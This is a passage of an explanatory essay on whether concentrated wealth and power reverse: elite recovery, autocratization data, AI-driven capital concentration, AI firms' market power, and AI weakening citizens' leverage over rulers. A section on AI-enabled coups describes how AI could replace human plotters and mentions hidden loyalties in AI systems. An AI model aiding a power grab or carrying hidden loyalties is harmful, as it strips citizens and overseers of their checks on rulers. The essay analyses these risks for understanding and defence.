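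An elite can quickly recover its position after losing wealth. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, 2021) compares white southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. By 1870, the households that had owned more slaves were substantially poorer. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

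Ager, Boustan and Eriksson think marriage and connections to other elite families may have helped, and that inherited skills probably mattered less. This is consistent with elites keeping some actual power after losing wealth, but it doesn't test the 2008 model, because the study doesn't measure what the families spent on politics. The study also compares white families only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far the people these families had enslaved caught up with them.

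### Whether governments shrink again after a crisis

Governments can also gain from a change and resist giving it up. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grows during wars and depressions, then shrinks only part of the way back. This pattern is known as the ratchet effect, after a wheel that turns in only one direction. The crisis leaves behind agencies, laws and groups that benefit from them. It also changes what people expect of government, which Higgs thought especially important.

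US federal spending rose from about 3 per cent of national output in 1929 to about 10 per cent in 1940, after the Depression. It passed 40 per cent during the Second World War and fell back to about 11 per cent by 1948. That was close to its level before the war, but more than three times its level before the two crises. The war also expanded the income tax, which about 4 million people paid in 1939 and more than 40 million paid in 1945. Employers began deducting the tax from wages in 1943 and still do.

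There are good reasons to doubt that crises explain most of the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world. In the United States, much of the later growth came from pensions and healthcare for an ageing population. The spending increase during the largest recent crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic, was also mostly reversed. Federal spending rose from about 21 per cent of output in 2019 to about 31 per cent in 2020, and was below 23 per cent by 2023.

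Higgs's case is stronger for emergency powers. In 1917 Congress gave the president wartime control over foreign exchange and trade with the enemy. Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close the banks in 1933, when there was no war. In 1976 Congress tried to end old emergencies and required presidents to renew new ones every year. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. Opponents of spending get regular chances to cut it because it needs new money every year, while a legal power needs no new money and stays in force until somebody repeals it.

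A government can stay larger after a war because of entrenchment, as when an agency with no remaining purpose survives because its staff and contractors lobby for it. It can also stay larger because voters saw it manage a war economy and decided they wanted it to do more. Total spending doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it is weak evidence about how often people are stuck with a government larger than they want.

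### How often countries turn back from autocracy

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg has the largest body of data on whether entrenched power is reversed. Thousands of experts help it rate how democratic each country is. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the institute's ratings of electoral democracy, which run from 0 to 1. It counts a country as turning towards autocracy if its score fell by at least 0.1 without a long pause, and counts the turn as reversed if a rise of at least 0.1 began within five years of the end of the fall.

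In one count covering 1900 to 2022, 98 of 204 completed turns towards autocracy (48 per cent) were followed by a reversal. Since the mid-1990s the share has been about 70 per cent. After 68 of the reversals the country ended close to its earlier democracy score, after 23 it was clearly more democratic, and after 7 it was clearly less democratic. A later count by Nord (2025), which runs to 2023, has 102 reversals among 198 turns (52 per cent).

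On average, the score fell for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and took another 3.7 to recover. Democratic collapse didn't rule out a recovery, since 39 of the 44 reversed turns that began in democracies passed through a period of autocracy, and nearly all of those countries became democracies again. In the seven cases where the country stayed clearly less democratic, the fall had lasted 5.6 years on average. Seven cases can't establish much, but Nord and colleagues suggest that slow declines might be harder to reverse because a government that gradually takes over the courts and the press destroys the organisations needed to restore democracy. When a junta suspends parliament for a year, the members and staff are still there to return.

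The five-year rule also leaves out some reversals. The fall of Argentina's last junta doesn't count, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery. The 48 per cent therefore covers only turns that countries reversed quickly, and the share they eventually reversed must be higher.

Two other studies are much less encouraging, largely because they ask for more.

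| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | 204 completed turns towards autocracy, 1900–2022 | A substantial recovery begins within five years | 48% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | About 20 returns to democracy after a spell of autocracy, since 1994 | The country keeps its regained level of democracy for five years | About 10% |
| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries where elected governments eroded democracy, since 1990 | The country regains its original quality of democracy | 16% |

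Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, point out that in more than half of the 68 cases where a country returned to its earlier score, it had not been a democracy to begin with. Among returns to democracy, about four-fifths of those before 1994 lasted at least five years. Only two since then did, in Mali and Malawi, and neither country was still a democracy by the sixth year. Somer and McCoy (2026) leave out coups and foreign occupations, which can end as suddenly as they began. Only four of their 25 countries (Guatemala, Poland, Czechia and Sri Lanka) had regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years.

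The studies are compatible because countries often get rid of a particular autocratic government fairly quickly but find it much harder to return to a stable democracy. Voting out a government that installed AI-assisted surveillance, for example, would count as a reversal by the loosest of these tests even if the next government kept the surveillance in place.

Bianchi and colleagues give two reasons why recoveries fail, both involving entrenchment. First, autocratic governments appoint allies who stay in office after them. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists after 2015, and the tribunal and a president friendly to the party obstructed the government that took over in 2023. Second, loyalists can block a new government for years if it follows the rules, but breaking the rules to remove them weakens the rule of law it wants to restore.

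New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had imprisoned, won Zambia's presidency in 2021 and promised to restore democracy. After some early reforms, his government stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. An entrenched power can therefore survive even when the people defending it are completely replaced.

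On the latest figures, reversals may be getting harder. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy at the end of 2025 and only 18 moving towards democracy. Ten of the 18 were recovering from an earlier decline. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those had stopped being democracies. The number in decline was down from a record 50 in 2021, but the report warns against reading much into this, because in some countries, such as Russia and Türkiye, the decline ended when they became stable autocracies.

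All of these scores measure political institutions, so they would not detect a captured democracy. A country with fair elections could score just as high even if landowners, or AI companies, reliably got the economic laws they wanted.

### How long autocracies last

Most autocracies end within a lifetime. In a 1999 survey of regimes since the Second World War, the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military governments had lasted a little under ten years on average, governments built around one man about fifteen, and one-party governments well over twenty. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party for 71. But one autocracy often replaces another. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz reported in 2014 that such changes made up about half of all regime changes.

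Old autocracies tend to be less likely to fall than new ones. This could be because rulers entrench themselves over time, or because fragile regimes fall early and leave the sturdy ones behind. Suppose that 100 autocracies begin in the same year, and that 50 of them are fragile, with a 20 per cent chance of falling each year, while the other 50 are sturdy, with a 2 per cent chance. In the first year about 11 per cent of them fall. After ten years only about 5 of the fragile ones remain, along with 41 of the sturdy ones, so the yearly rate has dropped to about 4 per cent even though no regime has become stronger.

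Autocracy doesn't seem to be inherently more durable than democracy. In *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, Chong and Gradstein used V-Dem's data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and found that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for the historical mix of cases. But the rulers in these records grew old and depended on other people to enforce their orders, so the records may be a poor guide to an autocracy run with advanced AI.

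### Whether the effects last for centuries

A regime's effects may outlast it. Many economists have found that places with a particular history, such as exposure to the slave trade, still differ from others centuries later. Morgan Kelly of University College Dublin argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these results may be statistical accidents.

Places near each other tend to be alike in climate, religion, income and much else, so the geographic patterns of two unrelated traits will often overlap by chance. Suppose a study compares 100 districts in five regions, and the 20 districts in each region have the same history and the same income. The study really has only five observations, and treating them as 100 makes the result look about four and a half times as precise as it is. An estimate that seems to be six times its standard error, which would almost never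 happen by chance, is really about 1.3 times, which happens by chance quite often.

Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with randomly generated patches. In most of the studies, these patches often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. When he instead replaced the modern outcome with random patches, the real history could still appear to explain them.

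Hans-Joachim Voth, who has written several studies of this kind, defended the field in his survey *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2021). Its defenders can reply that many studies offer more than two matching maps. They compare villages on either side of an old border, or trace an effect through the intervening centuries. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson tried to fix the problem in 2022 with a method for calculating how uncertain an estimate is when neighbouring places resemble each other. Kelly's test can't show that history had no effect, since a real effect that follows a patchy map would look much like an accidental one.

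The criticism is a good reason to distrust a claim spanning centuries that rests on a single map, especially if the researchers haven't tested it against random patterns. It applies less to the study of slaveholders' families, which follows households over eighty years and compares those that started out equally rich. It also applies less to the river towns that outlived their portages, because they stand at particular points on many different rivers instead of filling one region.

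## Whether AI wealth and market power would compound or erode

The slaveholders' sons who regained their families' position lived in an economy where wealth was of little use without workers. A planter who bought more land needed more people to farm it, and other planters wanted to hire the same people. If AI could do the work, owners would no longer face that limit, and large fortunes might keep growing faster than the economy. The firms that own the leading AI systems might also become very hard to displace. Either could happen without the other. An investor who owns 1 per cent of every AI company loses little when one overtakes another. A company could also stay dominant for a century without concentrating wealth, if every citizen owned an equal share of it.

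### Why fortunes might stop correcting themselves

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argued that he was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a future with advanced AI.

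Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have depended on each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and workers' pay rises. Suppose a country's capital is worth 100 billion and earns its owners 5 per cent a year, or 5 billion. If they double their capital and the return falls to 2 per cent, their income falls to 4 billion. If robots can swing the extra hammers, the return might fall only to 4 per cent, and the owners' income would rise to 8 billion. The outcome depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

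Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 per cent of income in rich countries. After full automation, Trammell and Patel expect its share to approach 100 per cent. That would raise inequality even if nobody's holdings changed, because people own much less equal amounts of capital than of labour. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work this out formally. If capital and labour are the only sources of income, and owning a lot of one doesn't make a person likelier to have a lot of the other, their formula becomes

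```
inequality = (capital's share)² × inequality of capital
           + (labour's share)²  × inequality of labour
```

Inequality here means the variance of the logarithm of what people own. Suppose it is 4 for capital and 0.25 for labour. Overall inequality is then about 0.6 when capital earns a third of all income, and about 3.2 when it earns nine-tenths.

This increase ends when capital's share stops rising. For inequality to compound after that, some people must keep saving more than others or earning higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect both. Many of the best investments are open only to large investors, and the share of American corporate capital held by private firms has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000. In the past, the founders of new firms regularly overtook people with inherited wealth, but if AI systems start the new firms, the profits go to whoever owns the systems.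 Heirs who squandered a fortune could also go back to work, but working would no longer help them much.

### How long a tax takes to work

Suppose an owner's wealth grows by 8 per cent a year after her spending, while the economy and the nation's total wealth both grow by 5 per cent. Her share of the nation's wealth then grows by about 2.9 per cent a year and doubles in about 25 years. The table shows what happens if the government takes a fixed percentage of her wealth at the end of each year.

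| Annual tax on wealth | Growth of her wealth after tax | Her share of the nation's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | doubles in about 25 years |
| 2% | 5.8% | doubles in about 87 years |
| 2.8% | 5% | stays the same |
| 4% | 3.7% | halves in about 55 years |
| 5.5% | 2.1% | halves in about 24 years |

A tax of 2 per cent buys time, but her share still rises. Waiting is expensive. If the government does nothing for 25 years and then introduces a 4 per cent tax, it needs another 55 years to bring her share back to where it started. If she can move half of her wealth out of reach, the same tax takes only 2 per cent of the total at first, and less each year as the untaxed half outgrows the rest. (No share can double forever. An owner who began with 1 per cent would have everything after about 160 years, and well before then her own growth would be pulling up the growth of the whole economy.)

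So a government can reverse this kind of concentration for as long as it can pass and collect such a tax. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier to justify than it is today, because society would no longer need to reward hard work. But they expect the tax to be harder to collect. Owners can escape it by putting new investment elsewhere, even if their existing factories stay where they are, and factories that don't employ anyone can go almost anywhere. With returns of 5 per cent, an investor who puts her new investment in a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other country. With returns of 100 per cent, she needs no more than a year.

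Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. Under a 2010 American law, foreign banks that hid American customers faced a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Swiss banks needed access to a much larger economy. A haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and then such a threat would no longer work.

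Wealth taxes have a discouraging record even without transformative AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2018 that twelve of its members had taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990 and only four still did in 2017. A tax on land would be harder to escape, because land can't be moved abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and a tax on them can't raise more than they earn.

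Growiec and colleagues conclude that policies are most likely to reduce inequality lastingly if they spread the income from capital, either by giving everyone some capital or by paying everyone an income out of taxes on it. Giving people capital could avoid the need for a new tax every year. In the invented example, a public fund that earned 8 per cent and paid out 3 per cent would grow as fast as the economy, so it could pay citizens a steady share of national income. The fund would not stop the rich owner's share from growing, though, and someone would have to pay to set it up.

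A national tax or fund also does little for people in countries that own hardly any of the capital. Poor countries have grown quickly by bringing modern equipment to workers who lacked it. If the equipment no longer needs workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end.

### Objections to the wealth argument

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that capital's share of income can rise a long way without approaching 100 per cent. If workers remain useful for something, the share approaches 100 per cent only if capital grows without limit, and owners will keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, the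 next machine must earn 33 per cent a year, no matter how many machines already exist. If it earns less, owners will stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 60 or 80 per cent.

This is a good reason to doubt that approximately everything would end up with the richest families, but a weaker reason to doubt that wealth would shift towards them. 80 per cent is at least twice capital's historical share, and a few people would still own most of the capital. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 per cent.

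Albrecht also thinks that a tax on capital would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, and returns are taxed at 20 per cent, capital must earn 6.25 per cent before tax. Savers invest less until it does, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. This argument leaves out what the government does with the money. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, replies that redistribution can clearly help the people who receive it, and that in such a rich society a very small tax would help them a lot. Once wages are a small part of income, workers also lose little when wages fall. The main drawback of the tax is then slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

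A more basic objection is that the argument only holds if people still own the capital. thezvi argues that if AI systems could hold property, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital. Governments might also stop protecting fortunes of unlimited size. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* likewise doubts that today's property laws would survive such a change. It also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they can satisfy everyone's material wants. Ownership would matter to people with neither wages nor capital, who would depend on others choosing to provide for them. Large fortunes can also buy political influence, which might be used to block the tax.

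### Why the leading AI firms might keep their lead

AI has several features that favour a few large firms. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Most of this money pays for a model before it has earned anything, and serving one more customer afterwards costs comparatively little, so a firm with many customers can spread the cost more thinly. Nvidia designs most of the chips that firms use for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. A newcomer must therefore compete for the same scarce supply. The United States and China hold more than 80 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, according to Nagar and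 Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*

Customers provide data that helps a firm improve its product, which brings in more customers. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton analyse this advantage in the conference volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce. They find that workers in countries that import AI could both lose their jobs and pay a monopolist's prices.

Leading firms can also use their AI to develop better AI. If better systems speed up research, these firms' lead over their rivals grows. This advantage shrinks if ideas leak to rivals or if further improvements become harder to find.

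AI may favour large organisations in the rest of the economy too. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much of the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among people on the spot, who can't pass it on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and by helping it process much more of that data.

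Their model can describe a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps that advantage if she falls out with the chain. While only she can have this knowledge, the model favours local ownership. Once the chain can copy it, central ownership is certain to produce more if

```
λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]
```

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number whose information the head office can process. λ is the factor by which the head office's coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without the head office. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If the head office can process information from only five of them, coordination must make effort 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership wins. If it can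 process information from all ten, 1.25 times is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain had software that told each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. But most of that rise came before modern AI, and companies that lead a concentrated industry can still lose their position. Walmart overtook Sears as America's largest retailer around 1990, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decision-making to keep some advantages, especially in rare situations that a system has little data about and in turbulent periods when a quick reaction matters.

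### Why they might lose it

The best AI model has seldom stayed the best for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it a year later. Over the next year, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI took first place. Two of the strongest challengers of early 2025, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, were founded in 2023.

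Models that anyone can download have also stayed fairly close to the leader. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the overall leader by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the lag at about a year. The lag may have changed since, and the same lag leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. A follower three months behind has 84 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only an eighth if it doubles every month.

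Prices have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Customers have benefited, but falling prices don't show that the market will stay competitive. Better chips and algorithms would lower a monopolist's costs as well. Growiec and colleagues also suspect that AI firms are keeping prices low for now to grow quickly. The price of kerosene fell by more than half in the 1870s while Standard Oil was buying up other American refineries.

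Turnover among models doesn't prove turnover among firms. If three companies each release a new model every nine months, in rotation, the leading model changes every three months, but the same three companies can stay on top for decades. Competing firms may also share suppliers and investors. Microsoft has owned a large stake in OpenAI, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which competes with their own models. The newcomers had rich backers too. Elon Musk founded xAI, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Billionaires can therefore still enter the industry, which is some protection against a permanent monopoly but none against the concentration of wealth. Better evidence of turnover among firms would be customers moving to companies that weren't among the leaders five years earlier and don't depend on the old leaders for computing power.

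The rapid obsolescence that Albrecht describes also helps challengers who can raise money. Trammell and Patel cite a rate of depreciation for graphics chips of 30 per cent a year. At that rate, hardware is worth 17 per cent of its original price after five years, so an early leader has to keep buying more to stay ahead. AI could also make smaller firms more competitive. Chatterji, Rock and Talamás, in another chapter of the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, argue that large companies lose some of their advantage in attracting talent once any start-up can use an excellent AI. But they expect data, relationships and physical assets to matter more, and large firms have plenty of those.

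### How earlier monopolies ended

Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American refining by around 1880. The federal government sued it in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered its break-up into 34 companies. By then its share had already fallen to roughly two-thirds, because prospectors had found oil it didn't control in Texas and elsewhere. The break-up didn't redistribute the owners' wealth. John D. Rockefeller received shares in each of the new companies, and became richer as their prices rose.

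AT&T's dominance lasted much longer. The government sued it in 1949 and settled in 1956, letting it keep its telephone monopoly if it licensed its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that many young and small companies then built on those patents, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut rivals out. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, roughly seventy years after it had become dominant. Some of them later merged, and in 2005 one of them bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

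IBM sold around 70 per cent of America's computers in the 1960s. The government sued it in 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later. By then, cheap small computers were creating a market that IBM didn't control. When IBM launched its own personal computer in 1981, it bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, so other manufacturers could buy the same parts and sell compatible machines. Microsoft and Intel became the dominant firms, and IBM lost about 8 billion dollars in 1993.

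Antitrust law was most effective when it separated a monopolist from something its rivals needed, but it was slow, and more recent cases have not been much faster. The government sued Google over its search engine in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that the company was an illegal monopolist. In 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, providing some of the competition the government wanted the court to restore.

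That may be harder to repeat if the dominant firms are the ones with the best AI. The newcomers who weakened Standard Oil and IBM found oil fields and uses for computers that the leaders had missed or couldn't control. If AI systems do the searching, the firms with the most computing power may find the next market first. Start-ups would still have a chance if the leaders sold them access to their best systems, as AI companies have mostly done so far. But leaders would have little reason to go on selling access if they expected to earn more by keeping those systems to themselves.

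## Whether AI would remove the checks on concentrated political power

A court can break up a dominant AI company, and a parliament can tax its owners, but only while judges and legislators dare to act against powerful people. They dare partly because ordinary citizens can make trouble for a ruler, by refusing to work, to pay taxes or to fire on a crowd. Several writers fear that AI would end this, so that whoever held power at the time could keep it. They disagree about details, but their case needs five premises:

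1. Rulers have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. This need let people force rulers to undo unpopular changes.
3. AI can do the work of those people.
4. Those who gain power as a result will use it to prevent a reversal.
5. No new check on their power arises in time.

Rulers have certainly needed people, and those who gain power usually try to keep it. The most doubtful steps in the argument are that AI will soon replace enough people to matter, and that nothing else would then restrain a ruler. These doubts are connected because slower replacement leaves more time to find other restraints.

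### What rulers have needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. The researchers describe two ways in which people keep economies and governments roughly in line with what they want. People do so deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also do so without intending to, because a government that let its people become sick and ignorant would run short of taxes and recruits. The researchers suspect that this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

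Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects to pay for wars. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, while it was still fighting with a mass army. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the world wars raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. Governments still depend heavily on workers. In the United States, personal income tax and payroll taxes bring in roughly 85 per cent of federal revenue.

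Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the waiting armed police let them pass. In August 1991 the men who had seized power in Moscow gave up within three days, after their troops failed to storm the Russian parliament.

A ruler's need for people doesn't always give them power. Stalin needed millions of workers and soldiers but gave them no say. People gain leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate as a group and survive doing so. Some groups have power even though nobody needs their labour. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. The right to vote can evidently protect people whose labour isn't needed, at least where others still do the work and might object if a government cancelled elections. So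 people's usefulness has often given them leverage, but it doesn't fully explain how they got it.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their income from resources, such as oil, that few of their citizens help produce. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and so pay more tax. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to lose such reasons to invest in citizens once AI produces the wealth, much as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens today. Their examples of states that depend on resources are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Norway. Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so resource income alone can't explain the neglect.

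Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross traces the modern meaning to Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied the term to states that receive large rents from foreigners. In 1987 Beblawi added the conditions that the state receives the money directly and that only a few people take part in producing it.

The evidence that oil harms democracy is mixed. In a 2015 review, Ross concluded that oil tends to make autocracies last longer. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but then governments took over the industry. If that explanation is right,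 oil strengthens autocrats mainly when they receive the money from it.

A government funded by taxes on AI wouldn't fit Beblawi's definition of a rentier state very well, because most of the profits would go first to private companies. If five companies paid half of all taxes, the government would have less reason to please citizens, but it would have to please the companies. Such a government would be closer to the captured democracy that Acemoglu and Robinson describe than to a Gulf monarchy. The comparison with oil would fit better if the government owned the AI systems.

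Institutions seem to matter too. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* attributes the resource curse to patronage and competition for rents, and suggests that impartial institutions can limit both. Norway had a parliament and a professional civil service long before it found oil in 1969. But, as a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected, Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions protected Norway from the curse. Alaska's elections remained competitive even though the state abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied mainly on oil revenue for decades. But Alaska belongs to a larger democracy with federal courts and a national army, so it couldn't easily have become a dictatorship.

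These cases suggest that an established democracy can survive losing its dependence on taxpayers. They don't show what would happen if it also stopped depending on soldiers and officials. Every oil state has needed people to guard the wells and run the ministries, even if it had to hire some of them from abroad.

### How many people AI would have to replace

People could lose their leverage over a government long before AI replaced all of them. Suppose a government takes in 100 billion a year, all of it from human work, and values an unpopular policy at 20 billion a year. If half of all workers strike, the government loses revenue at a rate of 50 billion a year and gives way. If AI produces 70 per cent of the revenue, the same strike costs only 15 billion a year, and the government can wait for it to end. Once people produce less than 40 per cent of the revenue, the strike costs the government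 less than the policy is worth.

The calculation changes if the remaining human work is what Restrepo calls essential. A strike by 5,000 technicians who keep the power stations running could stop everything, even if they produce little themselves. But a government can afford to pay so few people to stay loyal. Ten billion a year would give each technician 2 million. Shared among 5 million workers, it would give each of them 2,000, and the government might please them more by building hospitals. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a general theory on this difference in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), in which leaders who depend on a few supporters pay them privately, while leaders who depend on many have to provide things that benefit nearly everyone.

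People who try to seize power illegally have also needed a lot of help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could do work for which plotters now have to recruit soldiers and officials. If each person in a plot had a 1 per cent chance of refusing or raising the alarm, a plot that needed 1,000 people would have about 1 chance in 23,000 of getting past all of them, while one that needed 50 would have about a 60 per cent chance. These odds assume that each person decides independently. In practice, one refusal may lead to many, or a plot that looks likely to succeed may attract support, but a plotter would still be safer with fewer people to persuade. Developers could make it harder to use AI in this way by training their systems to refuse, letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no one person controls the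 most capable ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish inventing a method from using it widely, and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Organisations have to redesign their work, and they adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to rebuild their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to make society more resilient to many kinds of shock. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power.

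Their objection is strong where replacing workers depends on thousands of firms each finding AI profitable, because taxes would then continue to come from human work for a long time. It is weaker for surveillance and policing, because one government can order a system for a whole country and doesn't need to profit from it. A ruler might therefore stop depending on informers and riot police while still depending on workers, who could strike but would find it harder to organise.

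### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI as a tool of political control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. It combines 9,267 records of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs.

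It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Local governments buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if cameras caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which officials can't control and which affects whether people demonstrate. They found that fine weather increased protests less in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than in places that hadn't, as we would expect if facial recognition deters protest.

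The purchases also helped the companies. According to MIT News, firms produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning such a contract than in the two years before. Beraja and colleagues found that the firms innovated more for both commercial customers and the government. The government's fear of unrest thus led it to fund better AI, which made unrest easier to suppress, so the ruler and the supplier both had reasons to continue.

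The study can't measure the technology's effect on protest directly, and places that bought more of it may have changed their policing in other ways. Its protest records come from news reports, which miss many protests because China censors its press. China was already a one-party state with a large police force before it had facial recognition, so the results show that AI can help protect an autocracy but are not evidence that it can turn a democracy into one.

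The cameras did not make protest useless either. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the lockdowns imposed to stop COVID-19, and within weeks the government had abandoned most of its restrictions. The protests may not have been the main reason, since the lockdowns were expensive and were failing to contain the virus. But they were expensive largely because they kept people away from work, and a government whose economy ran without human workers could have kept people at home for much longer.

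### How a temporary advantage could last

A ruler might need only a brief advantage to gain lasting power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary surge of actual power, which they could use to capture institutions. This would reverse Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how citizens won the vote, in which citizens used a brief moment of strength to gain formal power. For example, a government that was a year ahead of everyone else in surveillance could disrupt the opposition before an election, win it, and appoint friendly judges for life, who would stay in office after the opposition had caught up.

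Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility but don't model it. They estimate how close AI is to progress that would make a sudden surge likely. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra researchers or computing power if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Over a period when Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That works out at about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated. So this kind of acceleration probably hasn't begun, although they believe the gain per point has been rising.

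Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose influence over government without anyone planning to seize power. In their account, governments adopt AI because they fear falling behind rivals and because it costs less than officials and doesn't question orders. Each decision may be sensible on its own. Citizens might even be pleased for a time, since services could improve and crime could fall while their influence shrank.

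They also think that trouble in the economy, culture or government would spread to the other two. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same. An attempt to solve one problem may also worsen another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people who once funded the government through their taxes would now depend on it for their income. A minister who wanted to stop a protest could threaten to suspend the protesters' payments.

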